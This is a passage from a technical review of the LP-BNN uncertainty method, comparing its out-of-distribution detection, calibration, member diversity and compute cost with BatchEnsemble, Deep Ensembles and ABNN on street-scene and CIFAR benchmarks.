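StreetHazards is synthetic. Hendrycks and colleagues placed three-dimensional models of foreign objects in a driving simulator and re-rendered each scene so that the objects have the right lighting and orientation. Earlier benchmarks used objects pasted into finished photographs, which can leave unnatural edges and shadows that a detector may detect instead of the object. The dataset has 5,125 training images with 13 classes and 1,500 test images. The LP-BNN paper says that the test images contain 250 unfamiliar classes, but *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes these as 250 different objects.

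BDD-Anomaly consists of real street photographs. Franchi and colleagues used a version with 6,688 training images covering 17 classes and 361 test images that also include motorcycles and trains. The 2022 paper uses a different version, which also holds out bicycles and has 810 test images, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

For both datasets, Franchi and colleagues used DeepLabv3+. Its encoder, here a ResNet-50, extracts features from the image, and its decoder turns those features into a label for each pixel. They chose it over PSPNet, the usual network for this benchmark, because PSPNet already acts as a kind of ensemble by combining predictions made at several scales, which could hide how much the tested method contributes.

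Franchi and his colleagues put LP-BNN layers only in the decoder. All four ensemble members therefore use the same kind of fixed encoder, and resampling the weights cannot capture uncertainty in the encoder's features. If the encoder represents a motorcycle much as it represents a bicycle, every sampled decoder receives the same misleading features. In a Deep Ensemble, each member has its own encoder, which may represent the motorcycle differently.

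The table also includes TRADI (the group's earlier method) and a second version of LP-BNN with group normalization (GN). ECE here compares confidence with accuracy pixel by pixel.

| Dataset and method | mIoU ↑ | AUC ↑ | AUPR ↑ | FPR95 ↓ | ECE ↓ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **StreetHazards** | | | | | |
| Single network | 53.90% | 0.8660 | 0.0691 | 35.74% | 0.0652 |
| TRADI | 52.46% | 0.8739 | 0.0693 | 38.26% | 0.0633 |
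| Deep Ensemble | 55.59% | 0.8794 | **0.0832** | 30.29% | 0.0533 |
| BatchEnsemble | **56.16%** | 0.8817 | 0.0759 | 32.85% | 0.0609 |
| LP-BNN | 54.50% | 0.8833 | 0.0718 | 32.61% | **0.0520** |
| LP-BNN + GN | 56.12% | **0.8908** | 0.0742 | **29.99%** | 0.0593 |
| **BDD-Anomaly** | | | | | |
| Single network | 47.63% | 0.8515 | 0.0450 | 28.78% | 0.1768 |
| TRADI | 44.26% | 0.8480 | 0.0454 | 36.87% | 0.1661 |
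| Deep Ensemble | **51.07%** | 0.8480 | 0.0524 | **28.55%** | **0.1419** |
| BatchEnsemble | 48.09% | 0.8427 | 0.0449 | 30.17% | 0.1690 |
| LP-BNN | 49.01% | 0.8532 | 0.0452 | 29.47% | 0.1716 |
| LP-BNN + GN | 47.15% | **0.8553** | **0.0577** | 28.66% | 0.1623 |

Together, the two versions of LP-BNN have the best result in five of the ten comparisons, the Deep Ensemble in four and BatchEnsemble in one. Neither version of LP-BNN alone is best in more than four. Without the GN version, the Deep Ensemble would be best in six, LP-BNN in three and BatchEnsemble in one. The word "competitive", which Franchi and colleagues use in both the preprint and their 2024 journal abstract, fits these results better than their claim of state-of-the-art results "for most metrics".

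The GN version of LP-BNN replaces batch normalization with group normalization in the DeepLabv3+ decoder and standardizes the weights of the decoder's convolutional layers. Batch normalization rescales each feature using its average and variance over the batch, and these statistics are noisy with only four images in a batch. Group normalization computes its statistics within each image, so the batch size doesn't matter. Both changes are separate from LP-BNN's sampling of weights from a latent space, and the table doesn't include a BatchEnsemble or Deep Ensemble with the same changes. The GN version's lead could therefore come from these changes, from LP-BNN or from both.

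The fairer comparison is between plain LP-BNN and BatchEnsemble. LP-BNN is better on three of the five measures on StreetHazards and four of the five on BDD-Anomaly, but many of the margins are tiny. Its AUC on StreetHazards is higher by 0.0016 and its AUPR on BDD-Anomaly by 0.0003. Its larger advantages are a lower ECE on StreetHazards (0.0520 compared with 0.0609) and a higher AUC on BDD-Anomaly, but its mIoU on StreetHazards is 1.7 points lower.

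### Small batches and low AUPR

Because the batches are small, each member's fast weights also train on only one image per step. Over 25 epochs on StreetHazards, the shared weights train on about 128,000 images, counting repeats, but each member's fast weights train on only about 32,000, and each update may reflect the peculiarities of a single scene. This affects LP-BNN's encoders and decoders less because all four members share them, so they train on the whole batch. BatchEnsemble's fast weights are limited in the same way, but in a Deep Ensemble every weight of every member trains on every image. Franchi and colleagues reasonably present their results as good despite this difficulty, but the tests may also understate how well LP-BNN or BatchEnsemble could do with more memory.

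The AUPR scores are far lower than the 0.97 to 0.99 on SVHN, mostly because unfamiliar pixels are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues report that unfamiliar objects fill 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average, in a version with three held-out classes. At that rate, a random detector would have an AUPR of about 0.008, so the scores of 0.045 to 0.058 in the table would be five to seven times better than guessing.

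They are still low in practical terms. An image with a million pixels would have 8,300 unfamiliar ones. At a threshold that catches 95% of them, the GN version of LP-BNN flags about 7,900 unfamiliar pixels, but with an FPR95 of 28.66%, it also flags about 284,000 familiar ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged pixels belong to an unfamiliar object. The Deep Ensemble does no better at that threshold.

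Calibration on the real photographs is also poor for every method. An ECE of 0.17 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 17 percentage points on average. Plain LP-BNN (0.1716) barely improves on the single network (0.1768).

Franchi and colleagues also show confidence maps for two BDD-Anomaly images with motorcycles. LP-BNN is less confident on the motorcycles than BatchEnsemble or a single network. These two selected images illustrate the intended behaviour but add little evidence beyond the average results.

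### Aleatoric or epistemic

Franchi and colleagues interpret cA and cE on corrupted images as measures of aleatoric uncertainty, and OOD detection as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that LP-BNN handles aleatoric uncertainty better than a Deep Ensemble and epistemic uncertainty almost as well. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which tests on the same two street-scene datasets, also treats OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty.

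The first half has the same problem as the foggy scenes in *MUAD*. Noise and blur destroy detail, but they were also new to networks that had trained only on clean images, so part of the uncertainty they cause is epistemic. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) call the corrupted CIFAR sets "out-of-distribution variants" of the originals in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, a paper on fitting several predictors into one network. Franchi and colleagues describe these tests as covering "dataset shift" as well as corruption, and in one place say only that the corrupted images involve "more" aleatoric uncertainty.

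An ensemble's advantage is also hard to explain this way because a single network can express aleatoric uncertainty by spreading its probabilities over several classes, and it can learn when to do so if its training data include noisy images. Sampling several sets of weights mainly adds information about where plausible networks disagree, which is epistemic uncertainty. If LP-BNN's low cE comes from more varied predictions, as Franchi and colleagues suggest, it is better evidence about epistemic uncertainty than about aleatoric uncertainty. A cleaner test of aleatoric uncertainty would include the corruptions in training, so that the remaining errors came mostly from detail lost to the corruptions.

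OOD detection is a better test of epistemic uncertainty, particularly on SVHN, whose digits are unlike anything in CIFAR-10. But the detector uses the largest averaged probability, which falls for either kind of uncertainty. A pixel on the edge between road and pavement may get low confidence because either label is plausible, and the detector would then flag it as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues found a related problem in classifiers with many similar classes, which often split their probability among several of them even when the image is familiar. They instead used the largest raw score, before conversion to a probability. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this cut the average FPR95 from 41.3% to 35.8% without changing the network. The LP-BNN experiments used probabilities throughout, so part of each method's false-alarm rate may come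 from the choice of score.

Disagreement among LP-BNN's individual predictions could help to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but Franchi and colleagues scored only the averaged prediction. Scoring disagreement wouldn't fully solve the problem, though. Wimmer argues in a thesis on uncertainty in machine learning that the usual ways of separating the two have conceptual flaws, including the popular one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

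## Diversity and cost compared with BatchEnsemble and Deep Ensembles

In the original experiments, a Deep Ensemble beat LP-BNN on most measures, so the case for LP-BNN depends largely on efficiency. Franchi and colleagues argue that it performs about as well as a Deep Ensemble with much less computation, and that its members stay diverse although they share most of their weights. Later experiments, some by Franchi's own group, cast doubt on both claims.

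### Time and memory as first reported

Franchi and colleagues measured the computing resources DeepLabv3+ used on StreetHazards, using a PC with one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and testing one image at a time. The multiples in brackets are relative to a single network.

| | Single network | BatchEnsemble | LP-BNN | Deep Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training time per epoch | 1,506 s | 1,983 s (×1.31) | 1,999 s (×1.33) | 6,026 s (×4.0) |
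| Training memory | 8,848 MiB | 9,884 MiB (×1.11) | 9,888 MiB (×1.11) | 35,392 MiB (×4.0) |
| Test time per image | 0.21 s | 0.56 s (×2.67) | 0.57 s (×2.71) | 0.84 s (×4.0) |
| Test memory | 1,884 MiB | 4,114 MiB (×2.18) | 4,114 MiB (×2.18) | 7,536 MiB (×4.0) |

Over the full 25 epochs, LP-BNN would take about 14 hours to train and a Deep Ensemble about 42. The VAEs add only 16 seconds per epoch and 4 MiB of memory to what BatchEnsemble needs.

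The saving is smaller at test time, when all four members have to process every image. At 0.57 seconds per image, LP-BNN would handle fewer than two images a second on this card, which is too slow for a moving car.

The Deep Ensemble's training memory was probably calculated rather than measured, because 35,392 MiB is about three times what the card holds. The figure applies only if all four networks train at once. Training them one after another would need only 8,848 MiB, slightly less than LP-BNN needs.

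On CIFAR-10, LP-BNN took 26.5 hours to train, compared with 52 hours for the Deep Ensemble. LP-BNN took about twice as long as a single network. This overhead was smaller on StreetHazards, probably because the segmentation network used there has LP-BNN layers only in its decoder.

### Diversity as first reported

The March 2021 revision of the preprint compares pairs of ensemble members using three scores. One of these, the ratio of errors, is the number of images that exactly one member gets wrong, divided by the number that both get wrong. Identical members score 0. A ratio of 0.98 means errors made by one member alone are nearly as common as errors made by both.

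The Q-statistic uses four counts of images: those both members get right (N₁₁), those both get wrong (N₀₀), and those only one gets right (N₁₀ and N₀₁).

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Q equals 1 if the members always succeed and fail together, and −1 if they never do. The third score is the ordinary correlation between the two members' errors. Suppose that out of 100 images, both members get 90 right and 4 wrong, and each gets 3 wrong that the other gets right. The ratio of errors is 6/4 = 1.5, Q is 351/369 = 0.95, and the correlation is 0.54.

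| Test images and method | Ratio of errors ↑ | Q-statistic ↓ | Correlation ↓ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Deep Ensemble | **0.9825** | 0.9877 | **0.6583** |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.5915 | 0.9946 | 0.7634 |
| LP-BNN | 0.8390 | **0.9842** | 0.6601 |
| **CIFAR-10-C (corrupted)** | | | |
| Deep Ensemble | 0.4193 | 0.9690 | 0.7568 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.2722 | 0.9874 | 0.8352 |
| LP-BNN | **0.4476** | **0.9595** | **0.7332** |

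LP-BNN is clearly more diverse than BatchEnsemble on both CIFAR-10 and the corrupted images. Its diversity is close to the Deep Ensemble's on CIFAR-10 by two of the three scores, and slightly higher on the corrupted images by all three.

On CIFAR-10, however, part of this diversity comes from LP-BNN's members making more mistakes. If each member had the same error rate as its ensemble, two LP-BNN members would both be wrong on about 3.5% of images, and exactly one would be wrong on another 2.9%. The figures would be 2.7% and 1.6% for BatchEnsemble, and 2.2% and 2.1% for the Deep Ensemble. LP-BNN's members would therefore also share the most errors, which averaging does little to correct. The comparison on corrupted images is fairer because the three ensembles have similar accuracy there.

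None of these scores applies to SVHN, because its images have no correct CIFAR-10 label. Franchi and colleagues show the members' predictions for only a few of these images.

### The re-test in *Make Me a BNN*

Franchi and a different team trained LP-BNN again as a baseline for a new method, the adaptable Bayesian neural network (ABNN), in *Make Me a BNN*, a paper at the 2024 computer-vision conference CVPR. ABNN takes a trained network and adds random noise to the scaling factors in its normalization layers. It then fine-tunes several copies of the network for a few epochs, adjusting only those layers and giving extra weight to different classes in each copy.

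Franchi and colleagues used ensembles of three members and trained every model on one RTX 3090 card. The unfamiliar images again come from SVHN. Training times are in hours and were similar for the two datasets. All other figures are percentages.

| Network and method | CIFAR-10 accuracy ↑ | CIFAR-10 ECE ↓ | CIFAR-10 FPR95 ↓ | CIFAR-100 accuracy ↑ | CIFAR-100 ECE ↓ | CIFAR-100 FPR95 ↓ | Training hours ↓ |
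|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **WideResNet-28-10** | | | | | | | |
| Single network | 95.4 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 80.3 | 15.6 | 80.1 | 4.2 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.6 | 2.7 | 22.1 | 82.3 | 13.0 | 69.8 | 25.6 |
| LP-BNN | 95.1 | 2.9 | 29.5 | 79.7 | 7.0 | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Deep Ensemble | 95.8 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 22.9 | 71.3 | 16.6 |
| ABNN | 95.3 | 1.1 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 3.4 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | | |
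| Single network | 95.1 | 3.1 | 23.6 | 78.3 | 8.9 | 57.6 | 1.7 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.9 | 3.3 | 20.1 | 66.6 | 18.2 | 60.6 | 17.2 |
| LP-BNN | 94.3 | 2.3 | 54.9 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| Deep Ensemble | 96.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 80.9 | 2.6 | 52.5 | 6.8 |
| ABNN | 95.0 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 77.8 | 4.5 | 51.3 | 2.0 |

LP-BNN no longer trains faster than a Deep Ensemble. It took 1.4 times as long to train with WideResNet-28-10 and 2.5 times as long with ResNet-50. The true gap may be wider, because the Deep Ensemble had three networks but its training time is listed as about four times that of a single network.

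LP-BNN also became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Its false-alarm rate is higher than BatchEnsemble's in all four comparisons and higher than a single network's in three. Its calibration held up better, with a lower ECE than BatchEnsemble's in three of the four. One of those three results is weak evidence for LP-BNN, because BatchEnsemble's accuracy of 66.6% with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 suggests that its training went badly. MC dropout, which trained as quickly as a single network, had an ECE of 0.6% and an FPR95 of 12.8% with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, both far better than LP-BNN's.

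The supplement to *Make Me a BNN* doesn't explain the reversal, but it shows that the training recipe changed from the original experiments. For CIFAR-10, Franchi and colleagues list 200 epochs instead of 250, five times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and horizontal flips as the only data augmentation, where the original experiments also used cutout. They give no settings specific to LP-BNN.

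The new recipe can explain only part of LP-BNN's decline. Between the two sets of WideResNet-28-10 experiments, FPR95 on SVHN rose by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 for the single network, BatchEnsemble and the Deep Ensemble, but by a factor of 2.9 for LP-BNN, from 10.3% to 29.5%. One possible cause is that the team trained its models with Torch-Uncertainty, whose LP-BNN layers cut the latent noise to a hundredth by default. If the re-test used that default, it tested an LP-BNN with very little noise in its sampling.

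Part of the extra training time may come from whether each member processes the whole batch or only a share of it. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) later trained a four-member BatchEnsemble by giving every image to every member instead of dividing the batch (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*). Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a Deep Ensemble and 15 for a single network. If the re-test did the same, three members should have taken about three times as long as one network. LP-BNN took 5.5 times as long with WideResNet-28-10 and 10 times as long with ResNet-50, so something else must also have slowed it down.

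*Make Me a BNN* also reports LP-BNN results on street scenes, but these are the 2021 figures, rounded, so they add no new evidence. ABNN detects unfamiliar objects slightly better than LP-BNN on both datasets and has slightly lower mIoU.

The original LP-BNN paper compared LP-BNN with a standard BNN only on the tiny LeNet-5, but the supplement compares them on the much larger ResNet-50. There, a standard BNN trained by variational inference reached 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CIFAR-100, while LP-BNN reached 94.3% and 78.5%. Other researchers have trained standard BNNs to about 95% on CIFAR-10, so this one was probably poorly tuned. Still, the result fits the claim that LP-BNN is easier to train.

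### BatchEnsemble as a single model

LP-BNN takes its structure from BatchEnsemble, so a weakness in BatchEnsemble could also affect LP-BNN. Zamyatin and colleagues asked whether BatchEnsemble's members differ enough to count as an ensemble. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with four members, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If four networks each give a probability of 0.91 to a different one of four classes, their JSD is about 0.98. If all four instead give 0.25 to every class, the JSD is 0 because their predictions are uncertain but identical.

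| Test images and measure | Single network | MC dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy ↑ | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE ↓ | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10 JSD | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 ECE ↓ | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 JSD | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
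| SVHN FPR95 ↓ | 31.8% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 19.9% |
| SVHN JSD | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration are close to a single network's, and its members barely disagree even on SVHN. In a second experiment, which used a small network without convolutions on MNIST's handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members agreed on almost every label for ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

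Zamyatin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. In a layer with m inputs and p outputs, k separate networks have kmp free weights, while BatchEnsemble has only mp + k(m + p). The ensembles that BatchEnsemble can represent therefore form a set of measure zero among all possible ensembles, much as a flat sheet has no volume.

BatchEnsemble limits how its members' weights can differ. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-1 matrix because the shared weights cancel. For example, [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and [[1, 2], [3, 5]] differ in only one weight, but their ratio, [[1, 1], [1, 0.8]], has rank 2, so they can't both belong to the same BatchEnsemble.

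The same argument applies to LP-BNN, which changes BatchEnsemble's formula only by replacing rⱼ with r̂ⱼ, so any set of samples belongs to the same family. Two samples from one member are even more alike because they share sⱼ and differ only in how they scale the inputs.

But a set of measure zero can still contain very different networks, so ruling out most combinations of weights doesn't show that the remaining ones make similar predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues didn't test LP-BNN, and sampling r̂ could add disagreement that BatchEnsemble's fixed vectors lack. The 2021 diversity scores suggest that it did. In those scores, BatchEnsemble's own members also differed noticeably, with a ratio of errors of 0.59 on CIFAR-10, in a larger network trained for longer.

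### Model size and initialization

Zamyatin and colleagues got worse results than the original BatchEnsemble paper reported, and they attribute the difference largely to scale. In the original paper, Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues also suspect that much of the reported gain came from the bigger networks and not from ensembling.

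The initial values of r and s may matter more. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared three initializations on CIFAR-10, using four members and a smaller WideResNet. Two drew the values from Gaussians with mean 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and the third set each value to +1 or −1 at random. The diversity score is the same quantity as the JSD above.

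| Ensemble and initialization | Diversity ↑ | Error ↓ | ECE ↓ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BatchEnsemble, Gaussian (0.1) | 0.007 | 11.0% | 0.058 |
| BatchEnsemble, Gaussian (0.5) | 0.026 | 10.2% | 0.041 |
| BatchEnsemble, random signs | 0.106 | 7.9% | 0.020 |
| Deep Ensemble | 0.086 | 6.7% | 0.014 |

With random signs, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than the Deep Ensemble but more diverse, although its weights still belonged to the set of measure zero. The Gaussian versions stopped training early in these runs, which probably raised their error rates. In other runs they trained longer and reached about 8% error, but their diversity stayed below 0.02.

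The starting weights may explain this. If r and s are independent of the shared weights, two members begin with an average cosine similarity of about 0.98 for the narrower Gaussian, 0.64 for the wider one and 0 for random signs. Zamyatin and colleagues used the wider Gaussian, so the similarity near 1 in their MNIST networks implies that training made the members more similar. This fits Gillis and Trappenberg's suggestion that the rank-1 changes are small compared with the shared weights and that the shared training signal overwhelms them. Random signs make the changes large from the start because two members have opposite signs on about half of their weights.

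BatchEnsemble can also work well in industrial settings, as Thuy and Benoit (2024) found in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*. They trained networks to recognise five machine parts in synthetic images, then showed them ten unfamiliar parts. With eight members, BatchEnsemble reached 98.65% accuracy on the familiar parts, compared with 98.53% for a Deep Ensemble and 97.72% for a single network. Its members disagreed as much as the Deep Ensemble's on the unfamiliar parts, and it was better at withholding doubtful predictions.

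Thuy and Benoit used LeNet-5 with about 81,000 parameters, far fewer than the 11 million in Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18, so small size alone can't explain why BatchEnsemble's members sometimes collapse into one model. BatchEnsemble took 1.85 times as long to train as a single network, even with 50% more epochs, while the Deep Ensemble took eight times as long. The small network helps explain BatchEnsemble's short training time, because a graphics card can process several copies of a tiny network at once with little delay, whereas a large network may already use most of the card's capacity.

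LP-BNN may be sensitive to initialization too, because its decoder learns to reproduce the members' r vectors and its s vectors work exactly as in BatchEnsemble. Franchi and colleagues don't include the starting values of r and s in the settings they list for the original experiments.

### What sampling around each member adds

LP-BNN gets diversity from differences between its members and from random draws around each one. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, separated these two sources in ordinary Deep Ensembles. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and image, text or molecule dataset. They then built ensembles of up to 20 members, with and without a distribution over weights around each member.

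Jordahn and colleagues found that sampling helped a single network but became less useful as the ensemble grew. They ranked five approaches from 1 (best) to 5 by the probability each gave to the correct answers on familiar data. One of these, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. With one network, SWAG's average rank was 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the network without sampling. With five members, SWAG averaged 2.4 and a plain Deep Ensemble averaged 2.7. With twenty, the plain ensemble ranked better, averaging 2.2 to SWAG's 3.1. Sampling still gave slightly better results on unfamiliar data, but it often worsened results on familiar data.

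These results suggest that sampling would have a small benefit at LP-BNN's usual size of four members. The benefit could be larger because the members share most of their weights, which may leave more variety for sampling to add, or smaller because LP-BNN samples only the input scales.

ABNN is a closer comparison because it also applies random scaling inside the network. In the *Make Me a BNN* supplement, Franchi and colleagues report that taking more random samples per copy made little difference, but adding a fourth fine-tuned copy lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 17.1% to 16.1%. However, ABNN's noise is typically a hundredth of full strength, so stronger noise might have more effect. Neither the 2021 preprint nor *Make Me a BNN* compares LP-BNN's results with the latent noise on and off, or with different numbers of samples per member.
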